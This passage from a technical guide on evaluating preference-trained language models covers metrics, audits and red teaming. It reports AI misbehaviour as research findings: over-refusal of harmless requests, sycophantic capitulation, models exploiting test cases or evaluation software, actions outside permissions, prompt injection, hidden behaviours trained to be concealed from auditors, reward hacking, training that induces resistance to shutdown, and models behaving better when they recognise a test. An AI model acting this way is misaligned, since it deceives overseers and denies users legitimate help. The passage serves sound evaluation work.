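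Preference training doesn't always reduce capability. Tülu 3 8B improved, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives almost the same average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, 73.7% and 74.0%. Verma's results with reasoning mode on and off show that the capability row should use the settings that users have. Its tasks should be mathematics and coding problems that a program can check.

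Many public benchmarks can no longer separate the best models because they are too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were close together. Saturation matters less when a benchmark is used as a guardrail than when it is used to rank models, because a score near the ceiling can still fall. But a saturated benchmark can miss a large loss of ability on hard problems, since the model may still solve all the easy ones. Problems that the incumbent solves about half the time are the most sensitive to a change.

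High benchmark scores also don't show that a model suits its users, so capability benchmarks work better as a check for lost abilities than as the main measure of success. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks and compared the resulting models with a baseline trained on labellers' example answers. Labellers preferred these two models to the baseline only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time, but preferred InstructGPT to it 73.4% of the time.

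### Harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal

Comparisons about helpfulness reward a model for doing what the user asks. If few of them involve harmful requests, the model may learn to carry those out too. Comparisons about safety often reward refusal. Because a short stock refusal is a safe reply to any request, the model may start refusing harmless requests too.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They applied DPO with different comparisons to a Llama 3 model that had learned from example answers. The LlamaGuard classifier judged whether answers were safe, and an LLM judge scored helpfulness.

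| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| DPO on safety | 90.4 | 35.9 | 63.1 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 30.0 | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| DPO on both in sequence, 16 samples per prompt | 99.8 | 39.6 | 69.7 |
| DPO on both together, 16 samples per prompt | 99.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 |

Training on safety alone made the model less helpful, and training on helpfulness alone made it less safe. The average rose in both cases.

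Huang and colleagues trace the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. A purely harmful request is hard to answer helpfully, and on such prompts more than 30% of the sampled answers received the lowest helpfulness score. Raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 did not help. Their method, MORA, combines these prompts with a request of another kind, so that an answer can be both safe and useful. They report an average gain of 4.6% when training on both goals together. However, their own results suggest that the conflict is less rigid than they claim, because ordinary DPO on both kinds of comparison improved safety and helpfulness over the starting model. Helpfulness was still 14 points below the level reached by training on helpfulness alone, so whether a developer sees a gain or a loss depends on which of these two models they use as the baseline.

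The training score can't replace either metric. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 20,000 comparisons into two halves. In one half, the prompt helped the model predict the chosen and rejected answers by similar amounts, and in the other the amounts differed more. DPO on the more uneven half produced a larger gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers, which looks like more successful training. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did worse after training on that half, by 1.28% on StrongReject and 4% on XSTest. StrongReject measures how much usable help a model gives with forbidden requests, while XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The differences are small, but a second model showed a similar pattern.

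### A safety gain that comes from refusing more

Suppose a candidate reduces harmful compliance from 8% to 2%, while its refusal of harmless requests rises from 3% to 15%. A test with only harmful requests would report a clear success. To see whether the candidate has become better at recognising harm or only more cautious, imagine that the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses above a threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is:

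d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The incumbent refuses 92% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.41 + 1.88 = 3.29. The candidate refuses 98% and 15%, so its d′ is 2.05 + 1.04 = 3.09. By this measure, the candidate distinguishes harmful from harmless requests slightly less well. Lowering the incumbent's refusal threshold until it also refused 98% of harmful requests would make it refuse about 11% of harmless ones, compared with the candidate's 15%.

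The effect on users depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 requests, the candidate gives six fewer harmful answers and refuses 1,188 more harmless requests, or about 200 extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. That trade-off may be acceptable if the harmful requests are about nerve agents but not if they are for rude jokes, so the developer should report harmful compliance by severity.

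A model can improve on most metrics in the vector by becoming less useful, so each of these needs to be paired with a metric that gets worse when usefulness falls.

| Metric to reduce | How a model can reduce it without being better | Partner metric |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Refuse more requests of every kind | Harmless requests refused |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | Decline to answer | Questions answered correctly |
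| Correct answers dropped when a user objects | Never change an answer | Mistakes corrected when the user is right |
| Similarity between answers to the same prompt | Give odd or random answers | Quality of the same answers |
| Private details disclosed | Withhold all personal information | Details given to people entitled to them |
| Actions outside the authorised scope | Ask permission for every step | Tasks completed within the scope |

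### Factual accuracy

Raters who can't check a claim may reward an answer for sounding complete, but the effect of preference training on accuracy varies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied RLHF and DPO to open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and truthfulness fell by 25% on average. The two projects used different models, comparisons and scoring, so neither result predicts whether a new candidate will become more truthful.

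The share of correct answers is not enough to measure accuracy, because it treats a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance alike. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer about half the questions. The vector should therefore have separate rows for correct and wrong answers. The remainder is the share of questions the model declined to answer.

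Answer keys also go out of date. A key from early 2023 may still give China as the country with the largest population, and a model that correctly answers India would lose a point. Before concluding from a lower score that the candidate is worse, the developer should check the key's answers to the questions that only the incumbent was marked as getting right.

### Calibration

Like a reward model, a language model should be calibrated, so that its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. To measure the error, the developer groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

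ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80% right, then another 500 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is half of 10 points plus half of 5, or 7.5 points.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that calibration error on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 0.007 before RLHF to 0.074 after it. The model's exam results hardly changed, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the worse calibration.

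The RLHF objective can cause such a loss by itself. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%, and A is right 60% of the time on questions like this. The reward model scores A one point higher, and β is 0.5. The best solution then multiplies A's odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. This raises A's probability to 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

If a model's probabilities aren't available, the developer can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer. This measures the confidence users see, but the result may differ from one based on the model's probabilities. A low ECE can be misleading. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score averages the squared difference between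 the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This model would score 0.21, while a model that is always certain and always right would score zero.

### Sycophancy

Preference training is only one possible source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines a total of 13 stages across five families of open models, from base models to released versions. Every base model was already more likely to give a wrong answer when the prompt mentioned it. Capitulation, in which a model drops an answer it has already stated because the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training, including those trained only to imitate example answers.

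The two behaviours need separate tests. For deference, the developer asks each question with and without a wrong suggestion and compares the accuracy. For capitulation, the model answers first, the user objects, and the developer records two rates:

capitulation = correct answers dropped after a wrong objection / correct first answers

correction = wrong answers fixed after a valid objection / wrong first answers

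If capitulation falls from 30% to 10% but correction falls from 80% to 35%, the model has become less likely to change its answers in general, whether they are right or wrong. Some objections should also name a specific alternative. When objections did so, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The developer can estimate how firmly a model holds an answer by asking the same question 20 times. The model should be less likely to abandon an answer it gives 19 times than one it gives 11 times.

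The test should also include longer conversations and user profiles. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that even random text from synthetic conversations made some models more likely to agree. Models became more likely to mirror a user's political views only when the conversation revealed something about those views. A test with only short, anonymous prompts can miss both effects.

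For advice without a correct answer, the matched prompts with opposite opinions measure how far the model follows the user. A human baseline like the one Cheng and colleagues used also helps, since people sometimes rightly approve of what someone has done.

### Diversity of answers

The effect that raised answer A's probability from 60% to 92% also reduces variety. A user who asks for a suggestion in each of ten separate conversations now gets A about nine times instead of six. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained by imitation and by RLHF to write summaries and follow instructions. The RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data, but their answers to the same prompt were much more alike in both wording and meaning. A preference test that shows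 raters one answer per prompt from each model can't detect this loss of variety.

A simple metric is:

diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt

A separate language model can measure how similar the answers are by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The prompts should have many good answers, as requests for stories or ideas do. Writing and brainstorming made up 57% of prompts in the InstructGPT data. The candidate and incumbent need the same sampling settings, because more random sampling makes any model's answers more varied.

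Different models can also converge on the same answers. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once. This doesn't show how varied each model's own answers were or whether preference training caused the convergence. But the test costs at most a few dollars per model, so a developer can repeat it with every new version.

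### Bias and privacy

Ordinary comparisons seldom test whether an answer treats groups fairly or protects private information. A model rewarded for being agreeable in general may therefore learn to agree with stereotypes or reveal details it should have withheld. Li and colleagues found that after preference training, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and leakage of private information by 12%. Performance on a test of moral judgement improved by 31%, and toxicity barely changed. These are relative changes, averaged over all the models and both training methods, so agreement with stereotypes rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

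InstructGPT also shows that one kind of harm can decrease while another does not. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. A single row for "harmlessness" would hide this difference.

To measure bias, the developer can change only a name or a group in a prompt and compare the answers, for example by asking the model to suggest a starting salary for the same CV under several names. To measure privacy, the developer can put a confidential detail in the conversation, state who may know it, and have someone else ask for it. User prompts can also become training data, so Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from theirs. A developer can check for memorisation by adding invented records to the training prompts and testing whether the candidate model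 reproduces them.

### Staying within the authorised scope

A model with tools can run programs, edit files and send messages. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that used a password it happened to find may score the same as one that finished the job within its permissions. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, which describes models exploiting visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They add that these cases do not show how common the behaviour is.

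The metric is the share of runs with at least one action outside the written permissions. A useful test includes tasks that would be easier if the model broke a rule, such as fixing a program when the fault lies in a folder it may read but not change. Some of the files it reads should also contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection, to test whether the model follows them against the user's wishes.

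The model's own report of what it did is not reliable enough to grade these runs. Parikh uses an environment that records an agent's actions independently of its statements. Such a log also lets the developer count the runs in which the model broke a rule and didn't mention it.

### Specifying one metric in full

The name of a metric leaves many choices open, and a developer who makes them after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass. This is an invented specification for unnecessary refusal:

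| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,500 harmless requests from ordinary use and 500 written to sound dangerous, reported separately |
| Unit | One request and one answer, with the settings that users have |
| Direction | Lower is better |
| Grader | A fixed version of an LLM judge |
| Grader's error | Finds 95% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other answers |
| Role | Guardrail |
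| Margin | May rise by at most 2 percentage points |
| Use as a reward | Never used to train or choose a model |

Ordinary requests show how often users will meet a refusal, and requests that sound dangerous show how well the model can tell whether a request actually is. Merging the two results would give a figure that depends on the chosen mix of requests. For tool use, the unit should be a whole run. If every step counted separately, a model that took 200 permitted steps and one forbidden one would look nearly perfect.

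*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends stating the units of every tolerance. A rise in refusals from 3% to 4% is one percentage point but also an increase of 33%, so a tolerance of "at most 2%" could either allow or forbid it.

Grader error changes the measured rates. If the judge finds a share s of real refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other answers, the true rate is:

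true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With s at 95% and f at 2%, true refusal rates of 3% and 15% are measured as 4.8% and 16.0%, an increase of 11.2 points instead of 12. But the candidate may have learned to refuse politely, by giving general advice that leaves out what the user asked for. If the judge catches only 60% of these refusals, the candidate's measured rate would be 10.7%, which hides about half of the increase. This is another reason to have people label a new sample for each model. Parikh reports the agreement between LLM judges and a human coder separately for each kind of behaviour, since a judge may recognise refusals easily but flattery poorly.

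Choosing a newer judge may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and were sometimes more biased.

A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of ChatGPT versions in which the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If 7% of 1,000 answers change at random between right and wrong, the score will usually move by up to 1.6 points even though the model hasn't changed. Running the incumbent twice shows the size of this effect for each metric.

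The incumbent and the judge must also stay the same during the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the same commercial endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model) twice, two months apart, and found a complete reversal in behaviour. If the developer measured the incumbent in June and the candidate in August, a change in the judge could look like a change in the model. Saving all the answers lets a new judge grade both sets if the old one becomes unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found that ten of the fifteen models it used were no longer available in August 2026.

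A metric's role determines how to respond when it changes. Besides the goal, which has to improve, and the guardrails, the vector can include watched metrics, which have no pass condition but may prompt a closer look. Some training methods also have a goal and guardrails. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes one that maximises a main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. However, keeping a score above a threshold during training means optimising the model for that score too, so if the release test uses the same score, the guardrail has become a proxy reward.

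Huang and colleagues used LlamaGuard to sort safe from unsafe answers when choosing training pairs, so a high harmless rate from LlamaGuard after training may partly reflect unsafe answers that the classifier misses. Using a metric to choose among many candidates also makes it a less reliable test, even if it was never part of the reward.

### Losses hidden by averages

Even a carefully specified metric can hide harm to a small group. For example, a candidate model could answer more questions correctly overall but get much worse in Swahili.

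| Language | Share of the test | Incumbent correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Spanish | 15% | 78% | 79% |
| Swahili | 5% | 70% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 79.2% | 81.0% |

A model's score in Swahili can drop after preference optimisation if most of the training comparisons are in English. If only 100 of 2,000 test questions are in Swahili, a measured drop of 15 points is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The developer can add questions in the less represented languages, report each language separately, and weight the results by actual use to get an overall figure. The same applies to groups such as children, beginners or people asking about their health.

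### Benchmarks that repeat one another

A longer list of benchmarks is no protection if they all measure nearly the same thing. For k benchmarks with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the number of independent benchmarks that would carry as much information about their shared average is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Twenty benchmarks with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The relevant correlation is between changes in scores from one version of a model to the next. Correlations across models of different sizes overstate the overlap between benchmarks, because larger models do better at almost everything.

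A second benchmark scored by LLM judges is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges' preferences with results on 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The preferences did not correlate with those results, and the judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety. Newer judges may do better, but a small set of questions with known answers still adds more than another judge-based benchmark.

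### Which known weaknesses still need a row

Much of the evidence for these metrics comes from models that few people now use. Queen and Zou (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, November 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how much of the original effect remained. They classed 22 findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the effect was left. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger.

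| Area | Expired | Weakened | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Invented references | Invented software packages, errors in specialist subjects | – |
| Sycophancy | Dropping correct answers when challenged | – | Praise that follows the user's preference |
| Safety | – | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | – |
| Reasoning | Counting letters, finding facts in long texts | Questions that need two linked facts | – |
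| Bias | More non-answers in Arabic than in English | Other social biases | – |
| Privacy | Leaks from meeting summaries | – | – |
| Randomness | – | – | Uneven choice of random numbers |
| LLM judges | Preferring abstracts written by AI | Preferring longer answers | Preferring their own text |

In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. A developer can now check for fake references with a small sample and spend more effort on errors in specialist subjects.

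Queen and Zou class a finding as "expired" based on its trend across the models, so some models may still show a strong effect. This may explain why they class dropping correct answers when challenged as expired, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found it in every open model with further training. The row should stay until the developer has tested the candidate itself.

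Queen and Zou also did not compare models before and after preference optimisation, so their results show which weaknesses are common in recent models but not which ones another round of training could bring back. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that the analysis has not been peer reviewed. For now, the analysis justifies shortening the tests for expired weaknesses, but not removing them.

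The findings that became stronger deserve the most attention. Preference training rewards something close to praise that follows the user's preference, and the matched prompts measure such praise directly. Judges' growing preference for their own text affects every row that uses an LLM grader. Uneven random numbers are a minor fault, but they suggest that a model's choices can become narrower while its other abilities improve.

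### A model vector

The metrics below are for a general assistant that can use tools. Their margins are invented, and a developer would set real ones according to the product and the severity of each harm. When an LLM judge scores a metric, people also label a sample of each model's answers.

| Metric | Grader | Role | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the incumbent on held-out prompts | Held-out raters | Goal | Above 50% |
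| Harmful requests answered with usable help | LLM judge | Guardrail | Rises by at most 1 point |
| Harmless requests refused | LLM judge | Guardrail | Rises by at most 2 points |
| Factual questions answered correctly | Answer key | Guardrail | Falls by at most 2 points |
| Factual questions answered wrongly | Answer key | Guardrail | Rises by at most 1 point |
| Calibration error | Answer key | Guardrail | Rises by at most 2 points |
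| Shift towards the user's opinion on matched prompts | LLM judge | Guardrail | Rises by at most 3 points |
| Mathematics and coding tasks solved | Program | Guardrail | Falls by at most 2 points |
| Difference between answers to prompts that vary only in the group named | Program and human sample | Guardrail | Rises by at most 1 point |
| Private details given to someone not entitled to them | Program | Guardrail | Rises by at most 0.5 points |
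| Tool-use runs with an unauthorised action | Action log | Guardrail | Rises by at most 0.1 points |
| Diversity of answers to open-ended prompts | Text-similarity model | Watched | None |

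## Looking for harmful behaviour that no metric covers

Each row of the vector covers a way that somebody thought the model might get worse. If preference optimisation causes a kind of harm that nobody thought of, the candidate can pass every row and still be harmful. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that standard evaluations detect only what someone designed them to measure.

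A fixed test can miss side-effects that show up in a model's full answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a Llama 3 model with a copy whose weights were edited to change ten facts. The two models scored almost the same on yes-or-no questions about personality and values. But when they wrote full answers, the edited model brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, described entertainers as political figures, and justified harm and deception more readily. Although one of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, no developer would have thought to include a metric for Albanian politics.

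A search starts from what the models write and looks for a description of what changed. It can find harms that the vector missed, but finding none does not show that none exist.

### Comparing answers before and after training

Pope and colleagues' method needs only the two models' answers, so a developer can use it on an incumbent and a candidate:

1. Collect a wide range of prompts and group them by topic.
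2. Have both models answer every prompt with the same sampling settings.
3. In each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe a difference between the models.
4. Give a judge model this description and answers to held-out prompts from the same group, without revealing who wrote them. The judge scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
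5. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance.

With 135 groups of prompts, testing each difference at the usual 5% level would confirm about seven differences between two identical models. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k that satisfies the following condition, and accepts the k differences with the smallest p-values:

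p_k ≤ 0.05 · k/m

The procedure keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to about 5%. If only one of 135 differences stands out, its p-value has to be below 0.0004 to be accepted.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. Across 36 personas, the method described the persona correctly from at least one group of unrelated prompts in every run. This was an easy test, because the instruction changed the answers in nearly every group. Differences were harder to find in a model that had been changed more narrowly, by training it to forget Harry Potter. They found none on prompts about personality and values, but on prompts that asked for facts about named people and other subjects they found an average of ten, including vaguer and less accurate answers.

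Kempf and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, then checked the proposed differences on 500 held-out prompts. One of their test models had been trained on risky financial advice. The comparison revealed that this model gave harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4% of the held-out prompts. The comparison did not reveal the main change in another model, which had learned to assume that the user was a woman, because that assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts.

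### Choosing which answers to read

Preference optimisation produces two figures for every answer, its reward and its change in probability, and both help people decide which answers to read.

A very high reward may mean that the candidate is exploiting a mistake in the reward model. Rewards are not comparable between prompts, so the developer should compare each answer's reward with that of the starting model's answer to the same prompt, then read the answers with the largest gains. If 40 of the top 50 begin by praising the question, that habit is worth measuring.

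The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, each comparing an answer's probability before and after training. Ranking answers by their log ratios reveals large changes that barely affect the average. Suppose the log ratio is 5 for 999 prompts and 50 for one about combining medicines. The average is 5.045, close to 5, but the answer about medicines ranks first. Longer answers tend to have larger log ratios, so a second ranking by log ratio per token is useful. Reviewers should also read a random sample of answers, because neither ranking shows how common a problem is.

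In a trial with real users, changes in a user's mood can also help testers choose which conversations to read. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for model behaviour. In one case, the assistant had promised for hours to deliver work that it could not do in the background. This method can miss the flattery that preference optimisation may encourage, because flattery seldom upsets the person who receives it.

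### Automated audits of models with planted behaviours

An automated audit uses a language model to investigate the candidate model over several turns of conversation. The auditing model tries different instructions and messages, uses the replies to guess what is wrong, and writes its next messages to test that guess.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such audits find a behaviour that was planted deliberately. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs on every model with each set of tools.

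| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages in many varied settings | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of many varied answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator wrote its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. A tool with a lower average could still be the best for a particular fault. The investigator identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. However, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 60 with chat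 alone. A developer worried about sycophancy would therefore want to use Petri as well.

The hardest models to audit first learned their behaviour from example conversations. Training with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single answers marked as good or bad, then taught them to conceal it. Across all tools, audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time.

Repeating an audit helps less than you would expect from the average success rate. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But in one group of models, ordinary chat revealed a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, at least one of five runs would find it about 28% of the time.

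These rates are only a rough guide to audits of a real candidate. Bad behaviour that training produced by accident may be easier to find than behaviour a model has learned to conceal. But the investigator in AuditBench knew there was something to find, which may have made its search easier. It also made ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, so a developer has to confirm each guess on new prompts before acting on it.

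### Red teaming by people

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports on twenty AI researchers who spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. The researchers documented eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Such failures depend on several people and tools interacting, so single prompts are unlikely to reveal them.

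Human testers do not always succeed either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another exercise, testers who could only exchange messages with the models could not tell which were deliberately underperforming.

Red teaming can make the candidate look worse than it is if testers work only on that model. They adapt their attacks to its weaknesses, so the incumbent will do better on the resulting prompts even if it is no safer. In a fair comparison, testers get both models without names, spend equal time on each, and repeat every successful attack on both. An attack that works 12 times in 100 on the candidate and 11 times in 100 on the incumbent is probably not a new problem. The developer should also record testers' vague impressions that something is wrong, such as the doubts some expert testers had about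 the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

### Effects outside the subject of training

The search has to cover subjects that the training comparisons never mentioned, because training one behaviour can change another. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced neither behaviour. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers in the rubber-duck style, with no mention of friendship, and the models began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the behaviour that the second stage didn't target appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. It never appeared in models given only the second stage.

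Both stages trained the model to imitate text, and the researchers planted the connection themselves, so the rates don't show how often preference optimisation has such effects. But preference optimisation also strengthens some traits, and a trait such as warmth may be connected to other behaviours without anyone planting the link. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to answer more warmly made it more sycophantic. They also found that merely instructing the model to show the trained behaviour brought out the hidden one in 45% to 56% of answers. A developer can therefore test for such connections with little compute, by telling the starting model to show the trait that the comparisons reward and looking for anything else that changes.

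Reading the training data may not reveal its harmful effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each strengthened one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many read like ordinary training data. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. After reading samples, 21 machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which was the correct answer for two-thirds of the datasets in the test.

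This training was also imitation, and the search selected datasets for their side effects, so the number it found does not show how common such datasets are. The effects were often small, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training. Earlier work by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), which Ye and colleagues list, gives more direct evidence about preference optimisation. Training on selected subsets of ordinary preference comparisons produced side effects that included a liking for a particular animal and an evil persona, but the researchers had chosen the comparisons to produce these effects.

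Reinforcement learning can also have wider effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study cited by Ye and colleagues, connects broad misbehaviour to reward hacking, in which a model gets reward without doing what the reward was for. Reward hacking is closer to RLHF than imitation is, because an overoptimised model also gets reward without giving people what they wanted. This does not mean that a habit such as writing needless lists would lead to equally serious misbehaviour.

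A released model has also had a side effect of this kind. According to Ye and colleagues, training data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after deployment. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that the company left this part of the training out of the next model. That training had also covered robustness against hostile agents, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks its removal probably explains why the new model is more vulnerable to prompt injection.

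### What a clean test shows about rare harms

A test with no harmful answers still leaves room for a rare harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful conversations a day, out of a million |
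|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 |

The bound assumes that the test conversations resemble real use, that the judge recognises every harmful answer, and that the trials are independent. If the judge catches only 60% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. Asking 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 answers, but they count as only 300 trials if each prompt either always or never triggers the harm.

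Showing that a rare harm has become more common takes even more data. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, requires about 235,000 conversations per model.

Targeted prompts help when a harm is concentrated in a recognisable kind of conversation. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the candidate gives dangerous advice in 5% of these. A million conversations a day would then include 50 dangerous ones. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three about self-harm and have only a 14% chance of including a dangerous answer. A sample of 3,000 conversations about self-harm would contain about 150 dangerous answers.

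If the targeted sample contained no harmful responses, the upper bound on their rate would be 1 in 1,000 for conversations about self-harm, and therefore 1 in a million for all conversations. These bounds hold only if the sample resembles what users write about self-harm, and they don't cover harmful responses on other subjects.

Developers can also search automatically for prompts that trigger a harm. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) did this in *WeirdChat* and found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. In one, a user asked for a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and the model gave instructions for the friends to cut each other's arms. When the researchers sampled many answers to the prompts they had found, some behaviours appeared about 1% of the time and others consistently. These rates apply only to the selected prompts, so they don't measure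 how often users would encounter the behaviour.

The search also exploited mistakes in the judge. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the researchers had to read examples and correct its instructions over several rounds. A developer who only counts the judge's verdicts may therefore mistake its errors for harmful behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

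A model may behave better if it can tell that a conversation is a test, for example because the company in the prompt is obviously fictional. This can spoil a comparison if the candidate recognises tests more often than the incumbent. The measured rate of harmful answers is:

measured rate = a · h_test + (1 − a) · h_real

Here a is the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, h_test its rate of harmful answers when it recognises a test, and h_real its rate when it does not. Suppose both models never give harmful answers when they recognise a test, but do so 10% of the time when they do not. If the incumbent recognises 20% of the tests and the candidate 60%, their measured rates are 8% and 4%. The candidate appears twice as safe, although both would behave the same with real users.

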